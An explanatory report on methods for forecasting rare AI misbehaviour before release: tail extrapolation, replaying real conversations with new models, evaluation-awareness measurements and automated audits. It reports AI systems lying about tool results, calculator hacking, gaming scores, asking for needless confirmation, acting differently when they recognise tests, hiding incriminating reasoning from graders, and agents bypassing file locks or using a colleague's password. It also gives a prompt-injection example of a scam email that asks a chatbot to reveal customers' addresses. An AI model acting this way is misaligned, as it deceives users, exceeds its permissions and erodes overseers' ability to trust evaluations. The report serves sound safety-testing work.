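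Zhou's larger samples give the straight line some indirect support. The toxicity scores ran from 0 to 1, and the ceiling at 1 distorted the results. After Zhou stretched the scale to remove it, the tails of the scores for four models were light and roughly Gumbel. The score ψ removes the ceiling on p in a similar way. But toxicity scores are not elicitation probabilities, so this does not settle whether the line is straight for other behaviours.

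Schwarzer and Niekum tested the forecast on real prompts marked as toxic in WildChat, a public collection of chatbot conversations. They measured the probability that a response begins with an offensive word. The forecast of the highest probability was too low for all eleven models. In one example, which they chose because the error was large, it was too low by a factor of about 60. Their analysis shows that a line through ten points is on average slightly too high when the tail is exactly straight, so chance alone would tend to produce the opposite error.

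One explanation is that the tail curves. Another is that the test missed a rare and dangerous kind of input that occurs in real use. Suppose that one in 5,000 messages to the bookshop's chatbot contains text pasted from a scam email, with instructions to reveal customers' addresses. A random sample of 1,000 messages has an 82% chance of containing none of these. In that case, the ten highest scores come from ordinary messages, and a line through them gives no information about the scam emails, although a million real messages would include about 200. The sampling method is sound, but the sample is too small to contain every kind of message that matters.

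If a model's behaviour on common inputs reveals almost nothing about how it handles rare ones, no method can forecast rare failures from a small test. Schwarzer and Niekum therefore propose training the model until the forecast becomes accurate. During training, they repeatedly split a large set of prompts into a small test set and a large set that stands in for real use, then adjust the model to reduce the forecast's error.

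In an experiment where small models had to keep a password secret, this cut the squared error by a factor of about 60. On the toxic prompts, a version that changed the model as little as possible cut it by a factor of about 3. A model could learn to score well without becoming safer, for instance by revealing the password later in its reply, where it would not affect the score. The researchers checked for this in a model with four billion parameters, which leaked the password in 388 of 8,064 sampled replies before training and in none afterward. They have not tried the method on models as large as those that leading companies sell.

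### Changing uses and users who adapt

Even a very large test can mislead if its queries differ from real ones. Jones and colleagues drew the test queries and the later queries from the same source, so they tested only the effect of having more queries. Schwarzer and Niekum tested the effect of a different type of query by taking the test queries from the mildest type of attack and the later queries from stronger types. This raised the squared error of the forecast for the original model from 3.1 to 13.8.

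Eshra and colleagues likewise found that their estimates varied substantially with how they generated prompts. They present the results as a controlled comparison between models, not as estimates of how often a behaviour will occur in use. Developers can make tests more like real use by drawing them from past conversations, and Jones and colleagues suggest updating the forecast with new queries after release. Neither step reveals a new kind of use before it begins.

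The forecast treats each query as an independent draw, whereas someone who keeps rephrasing after a refusal is in effect searching for the query with the highest p. Angell and colleagues had a model write 25 ordinary rewordings of each of 309 harmful requests, without tricks meant to defeat safeguards. The rewordings often changed p by several powers of ten. For a request asking how to make someone feel inferior because of their gender, Llama 3.1 8B's probability of a harmful answer was about one in seven million with the original wording and about one in 700 with the worst rewording. A forecast based on the number of messages a service receives may therefore underestimate how quickly its users will find the dangerous ones.

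Angell and colleagues accurately forecast the risk of unseen queries from measurements of others. But they divided the rewordings at random, so most of the unseen queries closely resembled tested ones, and there were only about twice as many unseen queries as tested ones. Jones and colleagues forecast the highest p for sets of queries up to 900 times larger than their tests. They expect the line to extend to billions of queries, but nobody has measured p for that many. A slight curve in the tail, or a kind of input that appears once in ten million messages, could have no effect on their experiments but still make a forecast for a popular chatbot badly wrong.

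A developer must also know which behaviour to forecast and be able to recognise it automatically. OpenAI had no release test for sycophancy in April 2025, so it had no scores to extrapolate from. Measuring p is harder still for agents. Angell and colleagues tested single questions on models that do not reason before answering, and would need to simulate the user to extend their method to conversations. An agent's chance of deleting a database also depends on the files and permissions it is given. At PocketOS, it depended on a token in an unrelated file. A tester would have had to include that file in the simulated workplace and then run the task thousands of times.

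## Replaying real conversations with an unreleased model

A forecast based on test queries can be badly wrong if people send different ones after release. A company that already runs a chatbot has millions of real queries it could test with instead. In *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, Williams, Sheahan and colleagues (2026) replayed old ChatGPT conversations with a newer model writing the next reply, and used the results to forecast how often that model would misbehave in use. They call this deployment simulation. OpenAI, where they work, now uses it alongside its other pre-release tests.

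### The five steps

1. The developer picks messages at random from recent conversations with its current model. It keeps each conversation up to the chosen message and removes everything after it.
2. The new model writes the next reply, under conditions as close as possible to those of the real product.
3. Software searches the new replies for kinds of misbehaviour that nobody has recorded before.
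4. For each known kind of misbehaviour, a grader (another AI model with fixed written instructions) decides whether each reply is an example of it. The share of replies it flags is the forecast.
5. After release, the developer applies the same graders to real conversations with the new model and compares the rates with the forecasts.

Suppose the bookshop wants to move its chatbot to a new model. It replays 50,000 old messages to the new model, and the grader flags ten replies that invent a delivery date. The shop therefore forecasts 20 such replies per 100,000. It needs a grader that recognises invented dates, but it doesn't have to think up questions that might provoke them.

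OpenAI's older tests cannot show how often a model will fail in ordinary use, because staff build them from requests that earlier models handled badly. The *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) states that error rates on these tests are "not representative of average production traffic".

### The forecasts for GPT-5.4

Williams and colleagues analysed about 1.3 million conversations from August 2025 to March 2026 with the reasoning versions of GPT-5, GPT-5.1, GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.4. They tracked 20 categories of behaviour. Eleven concern harmful content, such as hate or advice on violent crime, and most of the others concern deceiving the user, such as claiming to have finished a task.

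The researchers made the forecasts for the earlier releases in retrospect. For GPT-5.4, they registered forecasts on 6 March 2026, before the release. They then made the simulation more realistic and filed new forecasts, the main ones, on 20 April. This was after the release but a day before they first looked at the outcomes.

They compared the simulation with OpenAI's hard prompts and with the guess that each rate would stay the same as for the previous model. The hard prompts cover only nine of the categories, which gives 27 comparisons over three releases. In 13 of these, the real rate rose or fell by a factor of at least 1.5. The simulation predicted the direction correctly in 12 of the 13, and the hard prompts in seven.

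Three of the hard prompts' six errors concerned extremist content. No model had failed the hard prompts on that topic, so they predicted no change. Without those three cases, the simulation's lead would be much smaller, with nine correct predictions out of ten against seven for the hard prompts. The simulation's one error was on sexual content in GPT-5.2, where it predicted a fall of a third but the rate rose by two-thirds.

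The simulation also forecasts how often a behaviour will occur. OpenAI's *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026) reports that the median forecast was wrong by a factor of 1.5. For a behaviour that occurs ten times in 100,000 replies, a typical forecast would therefore be 15 or about 7. Some forecasts were much less accurate. The table gives six of the GPT-5.4 forecasts, per 100,000 replies.

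| Behaviour | Real rate for GPT-5.2 | Forecast for GPT-5.4 | Real rate for GPT-5.4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lying about what a tool did or returned | 65 | 198 | 207 |
| Asking for needless confirmation | 45 | 23 | 18 |
| Hateful content | 18 | 25 | 39 |
| Encouraging unhealthy reliance on the chatbot | 13 | 11 | 32 |
| Stating as fact something its own reasoning treats as untrue | 268 | 127 | 322 |
| Calculator hacking | 11 | 1.7 | 35 |

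Lies about tools tripled, and the simulation predicted this almost exactly. It also predicted a slight fall in replies that encourage unhealthy reliance, but their rate more than doubled. Unhealthy reliance is one of the harms that families allege in their lawsuits over ChatGPT.

Across all 20 categories, the simulation did not beat the guess that nothing changes. The researchers scored each forecast f by how improbable it made the outcome:

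L(f) = −[K log f + (N − K) log(1 − f)] / N,

where K is the number of flagged replies among the N they sampled after release, and a lower score is better. The simulation had the better score in 11 categories, but its average score was slightly worse. The test gave p = 0.66, meaning that if the simulation were no better than the guess, chance alone would produce a result at least this favourable to it about 66% of the time. Common behaviours count most in this score, so the error on false statements of fact cancelled out the success on lies about tools. Calculator hacking also cost the simulation a lot, but Williams and colleagues' figures show that it would have been slightly behind even without that category.

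Williams and colleagues stress that the simulation was closer than the guess of no change in eight of the 11 categories where the rate changed by a factor of at least 1.5. This is partly because the guess must be wrong by at least that factor in every such category. The simulation was closer in only three of the nine categories with smaller changes. A developer does not know before release which group a behaviour will fall into.

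The comparison with the hard prompts is more favourable but not conclusive. The simulation's rates scored better in six of nine categories (p = 0.047), but the researchers had corrected errors in their analysis after seeing the outcomes and say this result should not count as confirmation. The forecasts they registered before the release gave p = 0.13.

### Calculator hacking and the sources of error

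In calculator hacking, a model uses its web browser as a calculator while behaving as if it had searched for something. For example, a user might ask what three books cost together, and the model enters the sum into the browser and presents the total as a search result. The total may be correct, but the model misleads the user about where it came from. OpenAI classes this as a form of reward hacking.

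The behaviour first appeared in GPT-5.1. Williams and colleagues later ran their automated search on a simulation of that release and concluded that the search would have found the problem before release, although nobody had been looking for it. This was the only new kind of misalignment they knew of in the ChatGPT conversations they studied, and it was relatively common, so the result is weak evidence that the search would find rarer kinds.

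For GPT-5.4 the simulation forecast 1.7 cases per 100,000 replies, and the real rate was 35.2, about 21 times higher. To find out why, the researchers also had GPT-5.4 replay its own real conversations after release. Let F be the forecast made from GPT-5.2's conversations, S the rate when GPT-5.4 replayed its own, and A the actual rate. Then

F / A = (F / S) × (S / A).

S/A compares the same model on the same kind of conversations, so apart from chance it differs from 1 only if the simulated conditions were unrealistic. F/S measures the effect of the change in conversations between the two models. If F were 10, S 20 and A 60, the forecast would be too low by a factor of 6, with a factor of 2 coming from the changed conversations and a factor of 3 from the unrealistic conditions. The two errors can also partly cancel out.

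Unrealistic conditions caused most of the largest errors, including the one on calculator hacking. With perfectly realistic conditions, the worst forecast for GPT-5.4 would have been wrong by a factor of about 2.5. The researchers suspect that the main fault was in the software they used to run the model, which differed from ChatGPT's. They have since corrected it. Tools are a harder problem, because a web search may return different results today than it would have during the original conversation.

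This is fairly good news for the method, because engineers can improve a simulation more easily than they can predict what people will ask next. But GPT-5.4 came only a few months after GPT-5.2, and changes in what people ask could matter more after a bigger change in the product. Rates also varied from week to week with the same model, often by more than they changed between successive models. Williams and colleagues therefore suggest using the most recent conversations, though OpenAI's updates to ChatGPT's instructions may have caused some of the variation.

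### Evaluation awareness

Evaluation awareness is a model's recognition that it is being tested. If the model behaves better when it recognises a test, the results will make it look safer than it is.

Williams and colleagues measured evaluation awareness in three ways. They gave GPT-5.2 complete records of its own conversations and tasks and asked it whether each was real use or a test. They also used software to search the model's written reasoning both for statements that it was being tested for alignment and for metagaming, which is reasoning about how it will be graded or monitored.

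| Source of the conversations or tasks | Classified as a test | Reasoning mentions an alignment test | Metagaming |
|---|---|---|---|
| Real use | 5.4% | 0.018% | 0.12% |
| Simulation | 5.1% | 0.007% | 0.08% |
| Tests for scheming | 99.99% | 26.8% | 62% |
| Tests for reward hacking | 100% | 1.2% | 76% |
| SWE-Bench (programming) | 100% | 0% | 29% |
| AIME (mathematics) | 99.9% | 0% | 1.5% |

GPT-5.2 correctly classified nearly every ordinary test as a test, mostly from obvious signs such as exam-style questions. When it misclassified real use as a test, the user was often trying out the model's abilities or asking for help with schoolwork. It judged the simulated conversations much as it judged real ones. But in this comparison GPT-5.2 was continuing its own old conversations. A new model continues conversations in which an older model wrote the earlier replies, and it might detect the difference.

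Models mentioned alignment tests even less often in simulation than in real use. In the forum discussion of *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, one reply attributes this to tool errors and other surprises that make models suspicious even in real use, such as a file that somebody has changed since the model last read it.

None of the three measures is complete. *Improving Evaluation Realism with Inference-Time Compute and Deployment Scaffolds* (Ahlqvist, Guan and colleagues, 2026) treats what a model writes unprompted as a lower bound on its awareness of being tested, and its ability to spot tests when asked as probably closer to an upper bound. The *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026), which also compares tests with real use, cautions that a model may be aware of a test without mentioning it.

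Researchers disagree about how much awareness of being tested changes behaviour. *SayDo* (2026) tested how models controlling simulated robots handle hazardous tasks. DeepSeek V4.1 Flash acted unsafely in 24% of the episodes in which it suspected a test and in 39% of the others. The suspicion may not have caused the difference, since the most blatantly dangerous tasks could be both the easiest to recognise as tests and the easiest to refuse. In one episode, the model wrote that it was probably in a simulated test where the correct behaviour might be to refuse, but it still carried out the dangerous instruction.

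Experiments that directly change a model's reasoning have also given mixed results. *A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness* (2026) cites one in which adding or removing thoughts about being tested changed how often models acted covertly, and another in which this had little effect on the answers of openly available models. Still, *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (2026) reports that an outside evaluator declined to assess a leading model's alignment because the model mentioned being tested so often.

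### Agents and simulated tools

Replaying an agent's work is harder than replaying a chat, because each command depends on files and services that have changed since the original session. A developer could let the unreleased model act on live systems, but the model might then cause the damage that the test is meant to predict.

Williams and colleagues instead had a second model write the probable result of each command. They tried this on about 120,000 coding tasks that OpenAI staff had given to GPT-5.4. The second model could consult the record of the original task, a copy of the code as it stood at the time, a database of past commands and their results, and network services that it could read but not change. It could also run some commands in the copy of the code.

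To test the realism, the researchers showed another model a real and a simulated continuation of the same task and asked which was real. It picked the simulated one 11.6% of the time when the simulating model had none of these aids and 49.5% of the time when it had all of them, close to the 50% expected if the two were impossible to tell apart. When GPT-5.4 replayed its own tasks, its rates of misbehaviour were close to the real ones. The simulation predicted that GPT-5.5 would be more misaligned than GPT-5.4 in most categories, but the paper does not compare that prediction with GPT-5.5's actual behaviour.

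The record of the original task helps less when the new model takes different steps. If GPT-5.4 never opened a certain folder but its successor does, the simulating model has no recorded result to copy. A new kind of misbehaviour may well begin with such a step.

OpenAI has kept using the method on its staff's coding tasks. Before releasing GPT-5.6 Sol, the company found through such replays that seriously unwanted actions were more common with Sol than with GPT-5.5. In September 2026 it reported that, in a simulation of more than 54,000 tasks, GPT-6 Astra had received about half as many flags as Sol for the more serious misbehaviour.

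### Public conversations for outside auditors

Outsiders cannot repeat these forecasts because only the developer has its users' conversations. Williams and colleagues therefore also replayed 100,000 conversations from the public WildChat collection. Its contributors had free access to older OpenAI models in 2023 and 2024 and agreed to have their conversations published.

On average, the forecasts from WildChat were wrong by a factor of 2.44, compared with 1.75 for those from recent private conversations. The WildChat forecasts also correctly identified which of two models would misbehave less 64% of the time, when guessing would be right half the time. WildChat is free and more than two years old, but an outside auditor could still use it to get a rough idea of which failures are common. The auditor would often be wrong about a small difference between two models.

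The forecasts are much less accurate for behaviour that involves tools or long tasks. In *Can public chat data predict real-world AI misalignments?*, Sheahan and Carroll (2026) found that errors were about 37 times larger in the six categories most closely connected with agents' work than in the rest. About two-thirds of the WildChat conversations they used had at most two user messages, and 3% were only a greeting.

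Outsiders usually cannot read a model's full reasoning either. When Williams and colleagues hid it from the graders, the average error for misaligned behaviour rose from a factor of 2.5 to 3.1, a difference that could be due to chance. Sheahan and Carroll found a much larger loss for one category, in which a model presents uncertain information as certain.

The researchers could measure WildChat's accuracy only because they had OpenAI's private data to compare it with. The collection might be less accurate for another company's chatbot, whose users may ask for different things. Other developers could check this against their own records and publish the result without releasing any conversations.

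### The limits of replaying

The main study excluded much of what OpenAI's customers do. It left out temporary chats, business accounts, coding tasks, conversations with attached files, requests from other companies' software, and everyone who had not allowed OpenAI to use their conversations to improve its models. The bookshop's chatbot would be another company's software, so its conversations with customers would not be in the sample.

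The method also tests one reply at a time. In preliminary experiments, simulating several turns did not noticeably improve the estimates. But the method could still miss a fault that builds up over a long conversation, as sycophancy can, because the older model wrote all the earlier replies.

All the reported rates depend on the graders. Because the same graders judge the replies before and after release, a forecast can match the later measurement even if both are wrong. If a grader missed half of all lies about tools in both the simulation and real use, for example, the forecast would look accurate. OpenAI had checked the graders beforehand, but many of them rely on the model's written reasoning to detect deception. The company reports that GPT-6 Astra is less likely than Sol to include incriminating information in its reasoning. Some of the fall in flags could therefore be due to graders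 missing misbehaviour.

Like any test of limited size, a replay will usually miss very rare behaviour. OpenAI says its experiments could not measure behaviour that occurs less than once in 200,000 messages. Williams and colleagues suggest oversampling conversations where failures are likely and then correcting for the oversampling, but they have not yet done so.

Old conversations also can't include uses that don't exist yet. Few people ask a chatbot to manage their bank account until it can, so when a new version gains that ability, the developer has almost nothing to replay. That is when the developer knows least about how the model will handle such requests. The forecasts for the GPT-5 series don't test this limitation, because the models were similar and people used them in similar ways.

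Replaying conversations uses people's private messages. OpenAI automatically removed account details and identifying information beforehand, and the researchers published only overall figures. But software can delete a name more easily than it can detect that an unusual job and a rare illness together identify someone. Leaving out sensitive conversations would protect people better, but it would also remove many of the conversations in which a bad reply could do the most harm.

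### Automated auditing with invented scenarios

Developers can have an AI model invent situations that rarely or never appear in real conversations. The best-known tool for this is Petri, which Anthropic released in October 2025 and has since handed over to the nonprofit Meridian Labs. *Audit tools of the trade* (2026) describes how Petri uses three models. The target is the model being tested. The auditor receives a short instruction, such as to find out whether the target will help cover up fraud, and simulates the user and the whole environment, including the results of any tools. The judge reads the record and scores the target's behaviour.

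Anthropic's *Petri 2.0* (2026) reports tests of leading models on 181 instructions. Such tests let developers examine behaviour that a random sample of chats would almost never contain. In several scenarios, xAI's Grok 4 acted without being asked and then misrepresented what it had done. A developer can read the record of a specific failure like this and try to reproduce it.

Petri's scores depend on which scenarios people choose to write, so they don't measure how often a model misbehaves in real use. Suppose 20 of 100 scenarios give a model a reason to lie and it lies in half of those, or 10% of all the audits. Replacing 20 of the other scenarios with more of this kind would double the figure without any change in the model. Anthropic itself calls the mix of scenarios "largely arbitrary" and treats the scores as meaningful mainly for comparing models.

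The comparisons seem fairly stable. Sheahan and Carroll had a GPT-5.4 model judge responses from 15 models to 10,000 WildChat prompts. Anthropic researchers had also tested 11 of those models with Petri, and the two methods ranked 53 of the 55 possible pairs in the same order. One explanation is that a model's behaviour in ordinary conversations indicates how it would behave when the stakes are high. Sheahan and Carroll also offer a more cautious explanation, that common faults such as invented facts and poor refusals largely determine both rankings. In that case, a good overall Petri score would be weak evidence that a model avoids the rare, severe failures Petri was designed to find.

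Invented scenarios are also easy to recognise. Ahlqvist and colleagues gave models pairs of records, one from a Petri audit and one from real use, and asked which was more realistic. Claude Sonnet 4.6 chose the audit in 10% of pairs and GPT-5.5 in 1%. They then had the auditor write several versions of each step, revise them after criticism from a copy of the target model, and continue with the most realistic one. This raised the shares to 26% and 6%, still far below the 50% expected if the models could not tell the records apart.

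More realistic scenarios also exposed different faults. In the original audits, much of GPT-5.5's worrying behaviour consisted of drastic steps, such as emailing a regulator, in response to blatant wrongdoing. The realistic versions did not include such wrongdoing, so its scores improved. Sonnet 4.6's scores got worse because it had refused obviously harmful requests in the original audits but complied with harmful requests that were part of routine work. A developer relying on the original audits would have worried about the wrong problem in each model.

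*Probing agent overeagerness in realistic settings with continuation audits* (Lim and Neo, 2026) combines the two approaches. Lim and Neo take a real coding session from a public collection, cut it off partway, and have an auditor continue it towards a situation chosen to tempt the agent. In one scenario, the agent's password fails and a colleague's password is in a nearby file. In another, the agent has to change a file that someone has locked. A judge rated the continued sessions almost exactly as realistic as the real ones they came from, and clearly more realistic than audits Petri generated from scratch.

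Even so, the results don't measure how often the behaviour occurs in ordinary use, since most sessions contain no such temptation. Across three models, the share of audits with the behaviour ranged from 1% to 94%, depending largely on the scenario. The audits were more informative about how models respond to a rule. When Lim and Neo added a written ban on bypassing the file lock, GPT-5.6 Terra and DeepSeek V4 Pro stopped doing it entirely, but Kimi K3, from the Chinese company Moonshot, sometimes continued. A company that uses Kimi K3 therefore has good reason to enforce such a ban with permissions the model cannot change.
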